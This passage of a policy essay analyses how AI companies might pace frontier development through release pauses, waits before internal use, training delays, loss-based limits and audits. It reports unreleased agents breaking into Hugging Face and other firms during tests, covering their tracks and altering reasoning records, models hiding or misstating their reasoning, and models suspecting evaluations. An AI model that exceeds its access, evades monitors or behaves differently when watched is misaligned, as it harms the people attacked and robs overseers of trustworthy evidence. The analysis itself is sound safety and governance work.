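The lack of public reports supports the second step, but only weakly, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it. The case also shows an uncomfortable feature of iterative deployment, which is that the best evidence that the model was safe to release came after the release.

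Companies also use the fourth step when they argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's August risk report gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its newer ones have no severe hidden misalignment, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change is less likely within a small step than within a large one. But if testers compare each model only with the one before it, ten steps of one point could add up to a large change that no single comparison reveals. To catch it, they would need to repeat the full set of tests every few releases.

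The third step is the weakest, because some harm can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model it offers online, and Anthropic temporarily rolled back its public model Fable in 2026. But a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, or undo a break-in carried out with the model's help. A model that is one point better at finding software flaws might find a flaw that its predecessor missed in a system used by billions of people. Iterative deployment therefore works better for faults such as false answers than for help with serious attacks.

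### The cost of testing each release

Frequent releases mean more testing, but the amount depends on how much of the work testers must repeat each time. Suppose each release takes F weeks of work however small the step is, to set up the tests and run the standard ones. Each point of new ability takes another v weeks, because testers have to look for dangers that the last model couldn't pose. With n releases and g points of progress a year, the total is

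testing per year = nF + vg

Releasing models less often reduces only the fixed testing that each release requires. Suppose this takes 4 weeks per release, and each point of progress adds 2 weeks of testing. With six releases and 14 points of progress a year, testing takes 52 weeks. Halving the number of releases saves 12 weeks, bringing the total to 40. If progress then doubles to 28 points a year, testing takes 28 weeks longer, or 68 in total. Fewer releases would help overstretched testers, but less than they might hope. The saving would be larger if fixed testing made up most of the work.

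Frequent releases may also intensify competition. When one company launches a better model, its rivals have a reason to launch theirs sooner and to cut testing short. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

Brinton argues the opposite in *If it's not safe for the public*, saying that the delay between internal use and release "heats up the AI arms race unnecessarily". A company that can't see its rivals' best models may assume the worst and hurry. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either, so competition is a poor basis for choosing a release schedule.

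### Progress that stays inside the companies

Rarer releases give testers more time with each public model, but they also widen the gap between public models and the ones companies use internally. Brinton estimated this gap from a METR chart of Anthropic's public and internal models, which dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. By Brinton's own calculations, the best internal model was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 AECI points between late February and late September 2026, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable.

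If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as a point on the ECI, a 5-point gap is a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year, or about two months at twice that rate. We therefore can't work out from the gap alone how long Anthropic holds models back.

A gap of that size could arise even without deliberate delay. Suppose a company's internal models improve steadily by 28 points a year and it releases the best one every four months. The gap between its best internal model and its best public one is zero on release day and grows until the next release, so it averages two months' progress, or 4.7 points. Releasing models every eight months instead would double the average gap to 9.3 points.

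Such a gap can also hide a change in the pace of progress, as Mowshowitz observed of Anthropic's public models. The delay is serious if AI is helping to build its successors. Brinsa argues that oversight happens, if at all, between an internal advance and its disclosure.

Delaying public releases would not have prevented several recent incidents, because they happened during AI companies' own testing. According to Mills, unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the break-in, and its monitoring didn't flag what the agents were doing. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests without the safety monitoring used on public versions.

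Companies may also check their internal use less strictly than public use. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the company ran 133 million chats with contractors without these filters over the eleven months ending in April 2026. A risk report disclosed this in August.

Alan Chan, lead author of the intelligence explosion study discussed earlier, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He added that the tests published before a release may not reflect how the company has used the model. Delaying a release helps little if the most dangerous use has already begun inside the company. Anthropic judges in its own risk report that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

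### Keeping the best models internal

A company could also stop releasing its most capable models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported in November 2026 that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products built with them. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell what share of employees hold these views.

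Keeping a model internal would prevent criminals from using it, which is an advantage if the model is very good at breaking into computers. But it would do little about a model that escapes control during the company's own work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

It would also remove the kind of evidence that reassured METR about Opus 4.6, because outsiders could no longer test the model themselves or watch how people used it, while the company could keep using it to build better models. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. That is a fair objection to keeping models internal with no outside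 access.

But outsiders can review a model that the public never uses. METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, which covered Model 2, an internal model the company had no plans to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not those companies were about to release anything. Reviews of this kind can start before a launch, and fewer launches don't make them less frequent.

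The effect of fewer releases therefore depends on what outsiders can see between them. If reviewers have access to internal models, rarer releases could give them more time without leaving them further behind. If they have to wait for the public version, they get more time but fall further behind, and the company can use its best model for longer without outside checks. Access on paper may not be enough, since METR never tried Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

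### Code that people can't review fast enough

Human review of code could still fall behind even if companies gave testers as much time as they wanted. At Anthropic, people review the code that Claude writes, and in its essay on recursive self-improvement, the company expects this review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up. Engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so if people spent the same number of hours on review, each line would get about an eighth of the attention.

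This affects safety as well as speed. Anthropic's risk report lists code review among the measures that can block harmful actions by its models. If reviewers only skim the code, that protection weakens.

Waiting longer before each release doesn't help reviewers catch up if AI keeps writing code faster than people can review it. If people can review 100 changes a day and AI writes 150, the backlog grows by 4,500 changes during a 90-day delay. To stop the backlog from growing, the company would have to write less code, hire more reviewers or let AI do more of the reviewing.

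Anthropic has chosen the last of these for part of the work. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to its codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is useful, because very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed two-thirds of them, and it might share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

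### Tests that models outgrow

A test also stops being useful once models can do nearly everything in it, however long testers have to run it. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

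Extra time would help if testers used it to write harder tests, but those would go out of date too. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, so models would catch up with tasks four times as long in about eight months. Measuring how long people need for such tasks is also slow, because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are discussing how outsiders should verify companies' safety claims before anyone knows what a verifiable claim would look like. Spacing out releases would give researchers a few more months between models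 to work on this, but they might need years.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. In one of its evaluations, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This can affect even a well-designed test, because a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use.

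If a model avoids dangerous behavior when it suspects a test, testers may need many more runs to find that behavior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, testers would expect to see about 10 dangerous actions in 10,000 runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 400 of the 10,000 could reveal the dangerous behavior. Testers would then expect to see 0.4 dangerous actions, with a 67% chance of seeing none, and would need 250,000 runs to expect 10.

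If a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs, as AISI found, testers could make up for this by running more tests, but testing would take 25 times as long. If the model suspected every test, no number of runs would reveal a danger that it hides when suspicious. AISI's figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently when it was suspicious, and a model that also suspects a test during ordinary work would have less reason to change its behaviour. But testers can't assume that a good result will hold in real use. Anthropic accepts in its risk report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

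Watching models during real work avoids part of the problem, which is one more argument for learning from deployment. Usually, one AI model monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected in May. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

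Investigators had similar trouble after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Gioino, Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". With more time, people could read more of the records themselves, but they would still have to work out which parts to believe.

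## Measures that slow training, internal use or release

An AI company can delay a public release, its own use of a finished model, or the training of its next one. How much time a delay gains depends on what the company keeps doing meanwhile. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced measures of all three kinds at Anthropic, and OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

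### Holding back a release

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Its staff can still use those models and train their successors, so the pause does little to slow research. Like any decision to keep a model internal, the pause protects against criminals but widens the gap between public and internal models. Better filters are a sensible condition for ending the pause.

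OpenAI also faced dangers inside the company. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of the company's model development to its safeguards. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by strengthening the security of its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and working on alignment. These measures apply regardless of when a model is released. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses.

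Amodei wants the US government to be able to block the release, internal use or training of an AI model if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants a defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. Lifland still prefers giving the government this power to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

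### Waiting before internal use

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff can test the new model and continue capabilities research with the old one. Amodei calls this an experiment and suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it.

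A 14-day wait costs much less than 14 days of progress. Suppose, as an illustration, that research goes at 1.7 times its normal speed with the old model and would go at 1.9 times with the new one. In 14 days, researchers make 14 × 1.7 = 23.8 normal days' worth of progress with the old model. They would have made 14 × 1.9 = 26.6 with the new one. They are 2.8 normal days behind, which takes about a day and a half to make up at the new speed. The general formula is

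days lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose seven days. It could never lose more than 14 days on a single model, however good the model was.

The same wait slows research more when AI is improving quickly, because the old model is then further behind the newest one. This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. The next table shows research speed with the older model as a share of the speed with the newest one, assuming that AI improvements double research speed either every year or every three months.

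| Wait | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 90% |
| 60 days | 89% | 63% |
| 90 days | 84% | 50% |
| 9 months | 59% | 13% |

These figures compare speeds at a single moment. The full delay is larger, because slower research also delays the next improvement, and delays the one after that even more.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the accumulated delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model of AI takeoff to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. An SAR could fully automate AI research, and a TED-AI could automate nearly all white-collar work.

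| Wait for each new model | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer waits, Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A rule that covered only major new models would let a company improve its research tools in small steps without waiting.

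Amodei wrote in September that an extra "year or two" before the most critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would gain much less time than that. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, gaining a year would require waiting about 174 days. The real figure is probably higher, because the returns seem to diminish as the wait gets longer. A 14-day wait gains 2.6 days for each day of waiting.

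Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits would total 84 days, during which capabilities research would continue. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" if companies keep to it throughout the takeoff, and considers it useful practice for longer waits. The current wait adds very little time, but a company that has never kept such a promise would probably find a 90-day rule much harder to follow.

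### Stricter limits on internal use

Anthropic's wait applies only to research on capabilities. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would block almost all internal use for a fixed period.

1. During training, the company saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
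2. For a set number of days, staff may test the checkpoint for safety and keep training it, but may not use it for anything else.
3. When the period ends, the company may use that checkpoint in its own work.
4. The rule covers a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find. For instance, they may appear only when many agents work together, or when a model works on a long task or remembers earlier ones. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident.

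A fixed period gives testers time but doesn't guarantee that they will find a model's faults or that the company will act on what they find. Someone would still need the authority to stop the company from using a model that failed its tests.

annawang also quotes a much stronger idea from the AI Futures Project, which would allow only AI trained at least nine months ago to do AI research or help with it. In early December 2026, Anthropic could then have used models from early March or before. These would have included an early version of Mythos Preview, which most employees could use by late February, according to the METR chart that Brinton analyses. Anthropic would have had to do without every model it trained in the spring, summer and autumn, although it could still have sold them.

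Brinton would instead let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a stricter rule that a model may help build its successor only after the public has had it for at least 90 days. Patel thinks public use would help companies find and correct alignment problems. Outsiders would also know roughly how capable the AI systems doing the research were.

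Either rule would have a much larger effect if combined with Anthropic's pause on releases. Anthropic could not use a new model to improve its successor until it was willing to release the new model, so faster research would require better misuse filters. But this also gives a company a strong reason to decide that its filters are good enough. If a model could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids, releasing it early could do more harm than keeping it inside the company. A rule like this therefore needs someone outside the company to decide whether a release is safe.

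### Delaying training

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a specific worry about one prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

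Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic could lose customers by delaying a model six weeks even if the delay barely changes when AI becomes dangerous.

The effect is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Staff can keep running smaller experiments and looking for better methods with the models they already have. When the large training run begins in January, it can use whatever they found in November and December. The company mainly loses the help that the postponed model would have given its researchers for six weeks. In the earlier illustration, where that model would raise research speed from 1.7 to 1.9 times normal, the loss is

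42 × (1 − 1.7 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 4.4 days

The true loss would be smaller if the later model were better than the one it replaces. The delay also happens only once, whereas a 14-day wait applies to each new model.

But two or three days is a poor measure of the delay's value, because its main purpose was not to buy time before dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal or to find a better way to train the model's values, later models could benefit for years. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet judge how much the company achieved in this time.

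A reader replying to StanislavKrym points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow capabilities progress more than the training delay does. If the move removed 10% of the labour from capabilities research and compute stayed the same, research effort in Greenblatt's formula would fall to 0.9^0.55, or about 94%, of its previous level. Over six months, capabilities research would lose about ten days of progress. The loss of human researchers might matter less if AI systems now do most of the work.

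According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The AI Futures Project wants a broader pause that also covers research, as soon as possible. Short of that, Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block models once they reach a certain level of capability. A cap would slow the experiments that continue during Anthropic's training delay, but it would also slow safety research unless that research were exempt.

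### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI proposes that companies stop at agreed levels of capability until they have better safeguards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests measuring those levels by perplexity, which is closely related to pretraining loss.

A pretrained model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. For every piece of a test text, a program takes the probability p that the model gave to the piece that really came next, and calculates −ln(p). The average is the loss, and

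perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely pieces. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the right piece with certainty would score 1.

Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1. Small reductions matter because each one requires the model to predict the parts of the text that earlier models predicted least well.

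Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from one process, learning to predict a huge body of text, and that later techniques mainly harness the resulting intelligence. If so, perplexity should track the underlying progress better than a collection of tests for particular skills. Under the limits Kaplan describes, companies would each adopt common thresholds based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

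The distance between limits would matter a lot. At the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before February 2026, the company would take more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below the current level. At the much faster rate since then, it would take under four months. People who set a limit using the old trend could have very little time to prepare.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the piece, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That worry is reasonable if each company can move its own limit whenever it gets close, but less convincing if an outside body sets the safety milestones and decides whether a company has met them. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman proposed no such body.

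### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim and published Anthropic's own loss figures in response, but has several objections to basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Under a limit based only on loss, GPT-4o and o1 would have counted as equally capable, despite the 15.5-point gap between them on Anthropic's index.

Companies could also game the measure. To stay within the limit, a company could make a model worse at predicting the test text while leaving its other abilities almost unchanged. It could also choose a harder text, since each company tests its models on its own private code. For the same reason, a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic.

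Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous. If Byrnes is right that imitation makes language models safer, a limit meant to reduce the danger could lead companies to build AI in a more dangerous way.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. Evaluators could give every company's model the same secret text and calculate the loss per character, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. They could also add a limit on capability, measured after all training, which fits Pachocki's reference to "other measurements". This limit would cover reinforcement learning, but it would again rely on tests that models quickly outgrow or recognise.

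*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who argues that even an imperfect measure of loss might be better than counting training compute. Loss usually still falls when a company builds a better model without using more compute.

### Progress from new algorithms

Any of these measures would work differently if progress came from new algorithms instead of larger training runs. A pause on releases could still apply to every new frontier model, even one trained with very little compute. A wait before internal use could also still apply, if the rule covered any model that advanced the frontier. But the company would first have to notice how capable the model was, which could be difficult if a new method went from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.

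Waiting periods also have a gap unrelated to compute, because they slow only research that depends on newer AI. If human researchers found a better algorithm using last year's models, a 90-day wait would not have slowed them. It would matter only after they had used the algorithm to train a better AI, because they would have to wait before using that AI to improve the algorithm further. A nine-month wait would then be much more useful than a 90-day one, particularly if the new AI could otherwise automate all of the company's research.

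Delaying one large pretraining run would be the least effective measure, since researchers can develop new algorithms in smaller runs, and a very different method might not need a large run. A limit on perplexity would still work if researchers found a better way to pretrain language models, but it would work badly for an AI that learned mainly by acting and receiving rewards, because such an AI might be very capable without predicting text well.

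A cap on research compute would still slow the search for algorithms that take large experiments to find. But as methods became more efficient, researchers would learn more from each chip, so the government would have to lower the cap to keep the same effect. A more basic weakness of all the voluntary measures is that they apply only to companies that have agreed to them. If a small group could build dangerous AI with a few chips, promises by Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop that group.

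### Whether rivals would catch up

The most common objection to slowing down is that less careful companies or countries would take the lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research.

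The objection is weak against what Anthropic has done so far. In the earlier illustration, the 14-day wait sets progress back by a day and a half per model, and Lifland estimates that the training delay sets it back by two to three days. A company with a lead of a few months can accept both delays and stay ahead. Anthropic may lose more in sales than in research progress, especially while it is holding back releases.

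Longer delays would use up more of the US lead over China. According to Amodei, the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If only US companies adopted the wait, that delay could use up between a third and just over two-thirds of the lead. This comparison is rough, because the lead might grow or shrink for other reasons.

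Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can also slow China in other ways, such as restricting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. This answer works for a delay of a few months, but a two-year delay would require either a much larger US lead or an agreement with China.

The delay needed depends mainly on how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risk very small, and that an extra year or two could help greatly. Lifland thinks making such AI safe would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. If Lifland is right, no purely American measure is enough, because the US lead over China is far too short.

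### What a joint slowdown would require

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His plan for a slower pace has three parts:

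- AI companies give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry work together to control the pace of AI.
- The United States seeks to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and an accord published by the White House recommended similar measures for the whole industry. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not commit either government to slowing down, but they would need some way to discuss suspected violations if they ever agreed to do so.

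The AI Futures Project would reverse the order, pausing research first to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have US companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing their lead, and would try to slow China too. Under this plan, the United States would give up research progress before knowing whether China would cooperate. Amodei's plan avoids that, but AI could become much more dangerous during the negotiations.

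### Methods and chips that pile up

Slowing one part of AI development can also lead to a larger jump later. If a company delays training but keeps looking for better methods, it can apply all the ones it found at once when training resumes. annawang gives this as a reason to restrict the use of new checkpoints rather than the training of the next ones. A rule that blocked training until each checkpoint's waiting period had ended would also encourage companies to offer fewer checkpoints for testing.

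A short delay makes the jump to the next model only modestly larger. If a company's methods keep improving its models by 28 AECI points a year, a six-week delay would put the next model about 3.2 points further ahead of the last one than planned, and testers would have more new abilities to examine. Most of that progress would have happened anyway, but the company would put it into one model instead of spreading it over several.

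A longer pause in training could lead to a larger jump in capabilities when it ended. If companies stopped training for two years while research and chip production continued, the first training run afterwards could use two years of new methods and far more chips. A cap on research compute would slow the development of new methods but leave more chips idle. Governments could limit the jump by lifting the restrictions gradually, for instance by raising the permitted amount of compute every few months and testing the resulting models before each increase. They would have to agree on this before the pause ended, because companies would have the strongest reasons to use all their stored-up methods and chips once it did.

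Restrictions on internal use have a milder version of the same problem. During the waiting period for one model, the company can finish training a better one. But each new model has its own waiting period, so the company can't use all its progress at once.

### Checking that companies comply

Some rules would be much easier to check than others. In annawang's proposal, the auditor receives a model's hash before the wait begins. If the company later changed even one weight, the hash would no longer match, so the auditor could confirm that the checkpoint in use was the one the company registered and that the full period had passed. The same method could show when a company had finished training a model, which an auditor would need to know to check a nine-month rule.

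A hash can't reveal a model that the company never registered. To find one, an auditor would need to see what was running on the company's chips, or talk to staff who would know. This is one reason embedded evaluators, which Kaplan's article on loss also proposes, would help. They could compare a company's training records with its chip use, and might notice if employees suddenly had access to a better model.

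Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to check because it distinguishes capabilities research from other work. An agent that repairs a data-processing program might help with both safety tests and the next training run. If staff can use the new model for one but not the other, the auditor has to judge the purpose of each task. A ban on everything except safety testing leaves fewer unclear cases, and a rule based on public release leaves fewer still, since anyone can see when a model comes out.

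Checking rivals abroad would be harder. The US can't simply place an auditor inside a Chinese company, and China would want proof of what was happening inside American ones. Both countries might accept inspections of large data centres more readily than full access to their companies, but these inspections would not detect small projects.

### What companies would report

Governments also need better information about AI research to decide how much to slow it down. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and hard to compare. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors, and fund independent groups to develop the measurements.

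| What governments need to learn | What companies could report |
|---|---|
| How likely an intelligence explosion is | How they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers, and how far compute, data, long training runs and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress |
| Whether one has begun | The share of research contributions that AI makes, and how quickly algorithms become more efficient |
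| Whether people still have control | How they decide to widen internal use, where AI takes part in important research decisions, how people oversee it, and any incidents |

The spending figures would help researchers estimate r, the returns to research effort, and see how much more Anthropic now spends on experiments. Figures on the share of work AI does would be less reliable, because a company can count contributions in many ways and an AI system may be grading its own work. Chan and colleagues also suggest evaluations by accredited private auditors or government bodies, which could check such figures.

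Senior staff at the leading companies support these proposals. Chan's co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI. Companies could still object to reporting details that might help their competitors, but they could give sensitive figures to an auditor without publishing them.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. For example, a law could require a 60-day wait before internal use and extend it automatically if auditors found that AI had more than tripled the speed of research. Legislators could then debate the threshold now, instead of trying to agree on a response during the explosion.
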